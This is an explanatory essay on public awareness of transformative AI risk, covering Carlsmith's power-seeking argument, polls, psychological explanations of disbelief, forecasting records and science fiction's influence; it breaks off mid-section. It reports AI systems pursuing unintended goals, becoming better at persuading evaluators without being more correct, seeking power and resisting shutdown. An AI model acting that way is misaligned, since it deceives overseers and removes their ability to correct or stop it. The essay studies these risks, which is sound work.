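# Public awareness of transformative AI risk, and why it is hard to talk about

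## What is the risk, and what does it mean to be aware of it?

Public awareness of transformative AI risk is the extent to which people outside the field know of, believe in and care about the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon change society on an enormous scale, and that people may lose control of it as that happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which over 100 experts contributed, traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped found the field. Since then, AI systems have become more capable, and more people have an opinion about them.

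### The basic terms

Business writers use "transformative" for almost any change that AI brings to a company, but the technical sense is much stronger. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. His examples included systems that could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at roughly the cost of human labour. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the same threshold and places even the spread of AI surveillance well below it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. Someone who agrees with a pollster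 that AI will "transform society" may well be thinking of office software.

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. AI could be transformative without reaching that level. As Karnofsky pointed out, a system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enormously even if it lacked many other human abilities.

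The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk threatens everyone, and its outcome would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes a future in which everybody survives but humanity has permanently lost its power over what happens next, an outcome that is easy to forget when headlines focus on extinction. A conventional world war falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually recover.

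Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which distinguishes it from a chatbot giving a wrong or offensive answer. Loss of control is one of several routes to an existential catastrophe. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also describes a route through accident and misuse, such as AI helping someone create a highly lethal pathogen, but treats AI systems with the wrong goals as the more prominent concern in the literature.

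### The argument in outline

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the argument about wrong goals one of its most careful statements. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set it out in six premises, which reduce to five plain steps:

1. Companies will become able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans using an accurate picture of the world.
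2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build one whose goals are safe than to build one that only looks safe enough to use.
4. Some of the unsafe systems will go into use and will try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
5. People will fail to stop them, and humanity will permanently lose its power over its own future.

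An AI system can acquire goals that nobody gave it, which newcomers are likely to find hard to believe. Developers train a system on many examples and adjust it until it scores well, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The system can score well for the wrong reason. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend.

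Whatever a system is working towards, it will usually get further with more money and computing capacity, and with nobody able to switch it off. The claim about power therefore does not depend on the system having malice or feelings. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to contain it.

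Experts disagree about these risks. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others consider it implausible, either because they think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Their views differ because they disagree about what future AI systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and how much access and authority people will give them.

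Experts' estimates vary accordingly. Carlsmith first put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, called the estimate highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (cited in Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). A mean that far above the median implies that a minority gave much higher figures.

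Because the argument has so many steps, a reader can also consistently think that each step is probable and that the conclusion is improbable. If a reader gives each of Carlsmith's six premises an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent.

### Why the claim is now about the near term

None of the five steps includes a date, and for a long time the predicted dates were distant. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared working on the problem to combating overpopulation on Mars and thought such harmful AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Karnofsky himself thought in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims were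 right.

By late 2026, people are discussing transformative AI as something that could be years away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled every seven months on average since 2019. METR's own widely shared plot showed them doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR updated the plot with much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who produced the update, also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting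 harder to measure.

A person may now learn a good deal about what AI can do from general news without ever having met the argument that it is dangerous. For example, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He had found it with Claude, the AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. General news outlets covered the story at once, including Euronews in *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).

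AI is also speeding up the work of building AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the central finding, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully drives its own improvement less than a year away, but the width of that range makes the extrapolation uncertain.

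There is evidence on the other side too. METR found, according to Newsroom America's report on its November update, that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In February, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities that loss of control would require. Their evidence stopped before December 2025, so the growth in time horizons since then weakens that conclusion somewhat. It does not overturn it, because a time horizon measures how long a task a system can finish, not whether the system would resist correction or have the opportunity to.

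AI companies themselves treat the risk as near. A signatory of an October 2025 call to halt superintelligence research wrote in Asia Times that superintelligence is the stated aim of leading AI companies and an engineering goal for the coming decade. On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had disclosed a delay in training. According to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it.

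### The sentence that many surveys reuse

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The AI extinction statement carried weight because of who signed it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and a number of scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons also signed. Leaders from Meta had not signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

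DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that the statement's preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns, meaning that everyone would know this and know that everyone else knew it too.

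The sentence doesn't include a probability, a date, a policy or an account of how extinction would happen. That probably made it easier to sign, and certainly makes it easy to put in a questionnaire. Kestin and Soares used it word for word at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, and list two earlier surveys that had done the same, with agreement ranging from about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates to 70 percent of American voters. These figures need careful interpretation, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing that one more thing should be a global priority. Those who disagree may think the danger is imaginary, or may only think that nuclear war is worse.

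### From hearing to ranking

"Awareness" can mean at least five different things, and a separate question gets at each.

| What a person may have done | A question that would show it |
|---|---|
| Heard the argument | How much have you heard about the idea that AI could threaten humanity's survival? |
| Come to think it possible | Could that ever happen? |
| Come to think it likely | What probability would you give it? |
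| Become worried | How worried are you about it? |
| Ranked it above other issues | What are the most important problems facing the country? |

Pollsters and psychologists have names for some kinds of awareness. Stated concern is the worry a person reports when the pollster has already named the risk. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks important. Unprompted awareness, a stricter test of whether someone has absorbed the idea, means naming AI as a possible cause of human extinction when the question has not mentioned AI.

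Knowing where someone stands on one of these is a poor guide to the others. Kestin and Soares asked separately about prior exposure, probability and priority. Before the event, attendees who had read a great deal about the subject gave probabilities that were not significantly different from those of attendees who had read little. This was a self-selected audience of 89 people, so the result proves little about the public at large, but it does show that hearing about the risk and believing in it can vary separately. People also don't have to go through the five in order. Carlsmith thought catastrophe unlikely, at about 5 percent, and still called the chance "disturbingly substantive". Someone who reasons that way could rank the risk above every other issue without thinking it likely.

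The opposite case is probably more familiar. Imagine Ruth, who runs the office of a dental practice. Reading about the Riemann proof led her to a two-hour interview in which a researcher went through the argument, and no step seemed impossible to her. When pressed, she puts the risk at 60 percent within her daughter's lifetime, and some nights the thought keeps her awake. But when a pollster calls and asks her to name the most important problems facing the country, she says housing costs and hospital waiting times.

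She has heard the argument, thinks the outcome is possible and even likely, and worries about it, but she does not rank it above other issues. Her rent goes up in March, and she knows what a housing policy looks like and which candidates are offering one. She has no idea what anybody could do about AI. If the pollster had asked how worried she was about AI, she would have answered "very", and the newspaper reporting the poll would have counted her as alarmed.

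## Why do the arguments sound implausible at first?

Ruth believed the argument after hearing all of it in one sitting, but many people who hear it don't. Researchers have asked some of them why, and writers on AI risk have borrowed explanations from the psychology of judgment. Disbelief may also be a sensible response to this kind of claim, and the case for that is stronger than people who worry about AI tend to admit.

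### The reasons people give

The most direct evidence comes from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023), a study of Americans who rejected the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans had agreed with the statement and 26 percent had disagreed. For the new study, researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them whether they agreed with the statement and, briefly, why. This time 31.2 percent disagreed. One researcher sorted the explanations of 342 people who disagreed into themes, and another checked the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes.

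| Theme | What respondents wrote | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | Other problems matter more | 36% |
| Not extinction | AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| Not yet | AI is not a threat at the moment | 21.6% |
| Control | People control AI, or will | 8.8% |
| Benefits | AI does good, or will | 8.8% |
| Not capable | AI is not intelligent, sentient or independent enough | 5% |
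| Science fiction | The fear belongs to science fiction, or comes from it | 2.9% |

The most common objection is that other problems matter more than AI, which doesn't deny that AI is dangerous. Many respondents compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and others brought up climate change, which the sentence they were responding to leaves out. Younger respondents mentioned other priorities more often (43.3 percent, against 27.8 percent of older ones). A person who ranks AI below nuclear war may still want governments to do something about it.

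A poll three years later found the same pattern with a different question. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. So some of what looks like disbelief is probably a judgment about what to deal with first.

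Many respondents treated the fact that AI could not yet cause extinction as a complete reason not to worry in 2023. That conclusion also requires assuming that AI will not become dangerous soon, and that there will be time to react if it does. Respondents may have believed both things without writing them down. Some of the answers about control rested on the misunderstanding that AI can only do what someone has programmed it to do. Two respondents objected that AI has no body.

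Very few people mentioned science fiction, although people who campaign on AI risk often worry about sounding like a film.

The study is limited because its respondents were young (34 on average) and the researchers did not weight the answers to match the American population. They also counted only what people stated explicitly, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial of extinction. A deeper problem, which Rethink Priorities raises, is that people may not know why they disagree. Someone could find the idea ridiculous within a second and then, when asked to explain, write that climate change is more urgent. If that happens often, 2.9 percent is far too low an estimate of science fiction's influence, and a campaigner could answer every stated objection without changing anyone's mind.

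Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with the general public since. *Why They Disagree* (2025) did something similar with people who speak publicly about AI risk, breaking their arguments into chains of reasoning. Six speakers blamed complacency and denial for delaying work on safety. Two said that fiction and culture had conditioned the public to be afraid, and one attributed the whole discussion to status anxiety among men. These speakers are practised debaters explaining what is wrong with other people's thinking, so their answers are poor evidence about someone hearing the claim for the first time.

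### Explanations from psychology

If people can't fully report their own reasons, experiments might reveal them. Five mechanisms come up often in discussions of AI risk. The original evidence for them comes from experiments on subjects far from AI, such as spelling and bail, so each one needs a further step before it can explain how people respond to arguments about AI.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. They also tested messages on 1,063 people and found that, in every demographic group, existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise them. But the messages differed in many ways at once, so the result can't show which of these tendencies, if any, held the existential message back.

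**The absurdity heuristic** is the habit of rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd, before looking at the reasons for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, discussed it in a 2007 essay rather than an experimental study. The most closely related experiment is in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They gave students a character sketch of a graduate student and asked which subject he was probably studying. The students went by how well he fitted the stereotype of each subject and largely ignored how many people studied it. If people judge probability by resemblance, they will give a low probability to a future that resembles nothing they know. The study did not test this, but it is a reasonable extension of the finding, and it would explain how a person can find no fault in an argument and still think the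 conclusion is silly.

**The availability heuristic** is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether letters such as K and R appear more often as the first letter of an English word or the third. Most said the first. The third is correct, but it is much easier to think of words by their first letter. If people judge AI risk this way, it should feel small, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe on the scale of a world war.

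Internet searches provide some evidence that a vivid case can draw attention to AI risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero, despite years of expert warnings, until late August 2025. They rose when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. But searches measure curiosity, and don't show that anyone changed their estimate of how likely the danger was. Parents also had an obvious reason to look up a danger to their children, whether or not the case made it seem more common.

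**Psychological distance** is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. In some of the early experiments, published in 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to describe ordinary activities that they would do either tomorrow or next year. People described tomorrow's activities in terms of concrete steps and next year's in terms of general purposes. Researchers later applied the idea to climate change and found that people who see the problem as remote tend to be less concerned about it. This is a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction, since people may see a problem as remote because they already don't care about it.

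Distance fits the "not yet" answers well, but giving little thought to a distant risk isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who does so because they think dangerous AI is 100 years away may be wrong about the date, but has made no psychological error.

**Avoidance of thoughts of death** is an explanation drawn from terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders that they will die, often by clinging harder to their existing beliefs. In the best-known early experiment, which Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues published in 1989, 22 municipal judges in Arizona set bail for a woman accused of prostitution. The half who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, while the others set an average of $50. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will set off the same defences.

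This looks like the weakest of the five explanations. *Many Labs 4* (2022), in which 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a related experiment, found little or no effect from reminding people of death. The Rethink Priorities answers don't fit the theory well either, because respondents who were supposedly avoiding the thought of mass death brought up nuclear war and pandemics unprompted, as better things to worry about.

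**Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate quantities that keep doubling. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a rapidly growing series, such as an index of pollution, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give a figure below a tenth of the correct one. According to research that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, the bias also affects highly educated people, including those who know about it.

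### What doubling does to a forecast

METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI model completes half the time, makes the bias easy to see. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the best models at about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Suppose two people want to guess the horizon in November 2027. One of them assumes it will keep rising at the same rate. It rose by 26 hours in 20 months, or 1.3 hours a month, so twelve more months would add 15.6 hours and bring it to about 43 hours, roughly one working week.

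The other thinks in doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, twelve months contain 3.33 doublings, so 27 hours grows to 27 × 2^3.33, or about 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks.

The straight line and the doublings give the same figure for AI today but differ by a factor of six for next year. If both continue for another year, the straight line reaches about 58 hours and the doublings about 2,700, which is more than most people work in a year. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because METR used a newer and harder set of tasks in November 2026 than in March 2025.

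Extrapolating the exponential trend would still have underestimated recent progress. In March 2025, Ziegler and colleagues estimated that time horizons had been doubling every seven months. At that pace, a 50-minute horizon would grow to about six hours in twenty months, less than a quarter of what METR later reported.

People who know the trend well have also misjudged it. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recounts predicting in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model was then at about five hours. By February a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, decided that her forecast had been much too conservative and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR reported 27 hours in November, which was closer to her first guess than to her second.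 The change of tasks makes this comparison rough, but it suggests that people who know about the bias can overcorrect for it.

Even people who can picture a doubling don't know whether it will continue. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted METR's data to an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, and found that the steepest point had already passed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* replies that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling, and that METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues published in February 2026, and the shorter doubling time that METR reported in November counts against their finding. But their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and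 that part of their argument still holds, because any real exponential has to stop somewhere.

The unit is also less reliable than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a tenfold increase. This makes the early progress less impressive and the progress since 2025 more so. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent across every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human timings could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 270 hours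 anywhere from about 120 to 620.

Ordinary work is a harder test than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google found. People therefore have fairly good reason not to believe that, by next November, AI will do seven weeks of ordinary office work unaided.

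Exponential growth bias probably explains less of the public's disbelief than its popularity as an explanation among AI researchers would suggest. Most people have never come across METR's chart, so they can't be misreading its curve. The bias is more likely to affect people who follow AI casually, notice that this year's models are somewhat better than last year's, and expect a similar improvement next year.

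### The case for disbelief

Ruth's brother Dan listens to the same two-hour interview. He can't find the mistake in it either, and he doesn't believe the conclusion. He has good reasons not to, so his disbelief doesn't have to come from any of the five mechanisms.

People have long predicted the end of the world. William Miller, an American preacher, convinced tens of thousands of people that Christ would return by 1844. More respectable predictions have failed too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. His argument rested on exponential growth, so a person who had learned to correct for exponential growth bias would have found it more convincing. But harvests then grew faster than he expected, and birth rates fell.

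Predictions about AI have their own history of failure. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent recent claims. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Hinton, Amodei and Altman all signed the statement on extinction. Dan might fairly ask why he should trust their warning when their earlier predictions were wrong.

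A listener can put his doubt into numbers. Suppose one in every thousand predictions of the end of civilisation is correct, and a correct prediction always comes with an argument in which he can find no mistake. Suppose one in ten wrong predictions also comes with such an argument, because he isn't an expert and clever people are good at arguing. Out of 1,000 predictions, he will then meet one that is correct and about 100 that are wrong but look flawless to him. Failing to find a mistake should raise his estimate that a prediction is correct from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, so he should still think it is probably wrong.

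The length of the argument also gives a skeptical listener reason to doubt it, because people are bad at noticing how much each extra step lowers the probability of the whole. In a 1983 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Most people rated it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less probable, so a vivid account of how AI takes over, with dates and named laboratories, seems more likely than it should.

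Finally, no machine has ever taken power from the people who built it, so every estimate of the risk rests on judgment rather than past cases. AI researchers disagree widely, and an outsider has little basis for preferring an estimate of 10 percent to one of 0.1 percent.

Dan would have trouble finding a careful defence of his position. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that hardly any scholarly publications set out the sceptical view rigorously, and that the arguments for it appear mostly in popular media. A reader who compares the two sides in print may get a lopsided impression of how strong they are.

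### Replies to the case for disbelief

Failed predictions of human extinction are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone able to count them lives in a world where all of them failed, however high the risk was. This reasoning doesn't apply to the failed predictions of Ehrlich and Simon, since plenty of people would have been alive to see them come true.

Dan also chose to compare this prediction with predictions of the end of civilisation, most of which came from people with no special knowledge of any mechanism. He could instead have compared it with warnings about a technology from the scientists who were developing it, of which there are far fewer. Experts can also be wrong when they reassure people. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later the United States destroyed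 two cities with atomic bombs, which also had no precedent.

The choice of starting probability matters a good deal. If Dan starts from one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand and changes nothing else, he ends at about 9 percent. He can't determine from the history of prophecy which starting point is right.

A long argument is stronger than it seems, because if one step is true, others can become more likely. If AI becomes good enough at science and strategy to be worth fearing, companies will have more reason to use it and people will find it harder to stop. It also takes fairly strong doubts to reach a very low probability. To get the combined probability of Carlsmith's six premises down to one in a thousand, a person has to give each premise about 32 percent on average. If they grant that companies will be able to build such systems, the other five need to average about 25 percent.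 Some people do have doubts that strong, but many who dismiss the conclusion have probably never checked whether they do.

Dan calculated that AI has about a 1 percent chance of ending civilisation, and he wouldn't board an aeroplane with a 1 percent chance of crashing. He can reasonably say that he doesn't expect AI to end civilisation, but it is harder to say that nobody should look into it. Dan replies that if a small chance of an enormous loss is always enough, anyone with a frightening enough story can claim his attention, and he will never get through them all. Some independent sign that this story differs from the others would help him.

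### How past AI forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored the previous 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

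Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that estimate. He had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

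He thinks he went wrong partly by misreading the scale. When progress is exponential, a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, but it looks negligible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a test on which scores crept from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024. Many people concluded that real progress was years away, but it came within months. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in contests that began in 2021, and in the 2023 round the experts underestimated it by even more.

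Todd's record is consistent with AI Forecast Ledger, which deliberately collects the loudest claims, mostly from company leaders and celebrities. The most prominent people expected progress too early and nearly everyone else expected it too late, so a person who knew only the prominent forecasts would conclude that AI is overhyped. There are reasons to be careful with Todd's record too. He had already argued in public that very advanced AI could arrive by 2030, he chose which forecasts to examine, and his record covers only 18 months.

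Like Dan, superforecasters tend to start from how often things have happened before and to distrust dramatic stories. This habit led them to forecast AI capabilities poorly, but it worked for the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

These forecasts are all about what AI can do or how much money it makes. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in the same way. The record is strong evidence against "not yet", since people who gave that answer in 2023 were mostly relying on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will have unsafe goals, or whether people will manage to stop them if they do. If Dan mainly doubts those steps, a score of 94 percent on a mathematics test gives him little reason to change his mind.

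## Does science fiction make the risk easier or harder to believe?

Suppose Ruth tells a colleague at the dental practice about the interview, and the colleague says, "Oh, like *The Terminator*?" The colleague quickly understands that Ruth means machines that people can't stop, but she may also assume the danger is fictional.

Science fiction could make the risk easier or harder to believe, and people disagree about which effect matters more. Some say films make it easier by giving everyone a picture of something that has never happened. Others say people treat the idea as entertainment, and that the picture is wrong anyway because it shows malicious robots and a hero who wins. Trippenbach and colleagues think films such as *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* help audiences understand loss of control, but leave them with the impression that an AI takeover is in the same category as superhero villains.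 Only 2.9 percent of the Americans who rejected the extinction statement gave science fiction as a reason, though that may understate its influence.

### What the films show

Stories about creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, gives several reasons why film-makers keep returning to this story, none of which bears on whether it could come true. Actors have bodies, so the AI usually becomes a humanoid robot. A plot needs conflict, so a perfect world makes a dull story. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier hits.

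The *Terminator* films are closer to the argument about AI risk than their reputation suggests. Skynet, the military computer network in the films, attacks humanity after its operators panic and try to switch it off, and resistance to being switched off is also part of Carlsmith's argument. But the films cover this in a few lines of dialogue, and people remember a metal skeleton with a gun, which the argument doesn't depend on. Unlike in the argument, the humans in the films often win.

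A person who knows only the film version of the risk can therefore reject it for good reasons. If the danger is an angry robot, it is sensible to reply that AI has no body or isn't sentient, as some people in the Rethink Priorities study did. Films could contribute to objections like these even when nobody mentions a film.

News outlets reinforce the film version. According to the Royal Society, many British outlets prefer to use an image of the Terminator when they discuss AI safety. Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014), by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, collects examples from coverage of a United Nations meeting about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" with a still from *RoboCop*, and Reuters chose a picture from *The Terminator*. Editors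 usually pick the headlines and images, and several writers told Carpenter they were dismayed by how their articles looked in print. Her examples are more than ten years old and aren't a systematic count, so they don't show how common the practice is now.

### What audiences make of the films

The idea that machines might overtake people was familiar in Britain well before ChatGPT. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people about eight hopes and fears for AI. Forty-four percent had already heard the idea that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Thirty percent thought this likely to happen and 16 percent thought it unlikely, but only about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetime. The survey's wording is much milder than a film plot, since computers could become more powerful than people without attacking anyone.

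Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend. A quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, which fits the complaint that films give people the wrong picture. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. The survey doesn't show where the others got the idea of robots.

Interviews give a fuller account of how people use films when they think about AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they expected to happen.

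Fifty of the 60 participants brought up science fiction without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Many could describe a bad future just by naming a film, while their good futures were vague and often involved only small improvements, such as a smarter vacuum cleaner. This is fairly strong evidence that people's idea of a bad future comes from films, at least among young people with no technical training.

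Only six of the students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. Most thought that it exaggerated something true, and they typically placed its worst futures 100 to 200 years away. If other people think this way too, science fiction may mainly affect when people expect the danger to arrive. A person can accept that machines might one day escape human control and still feel no need to act, which resembles the "not yet" answers that Americans gave to Rethink Priorities.

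Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. They inferred this from the interviews and did not measure it. A few students had reacted against the gloom of the films and become more positive about AI. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films because they had used AI themselves. Some thought using a chatbot made the films look less far-fetched, while others thought it showed how exaggerated they were.

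### Experiments on fiction and its labels

Interviews can't separate the effect of films from everything else a person has seen and heard. Psychologists found that people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. This supports the view that fiction makes unfamiliar machines easier to picture, though people can picture a robot without believing that it poses a danger.

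The closest test of a label that sounds like science fiction concerns autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots". Carpenter and her fellow political scientist Kevin Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and compared attitudes to "autonomous weapons" with attitudes to "killer robots", as they described on the website Good Authority. To find out whether thinking about films changed the answers, they asked half the sample which science fiction films they had seen and then about the weapons, and asked the other half in the reverse order.

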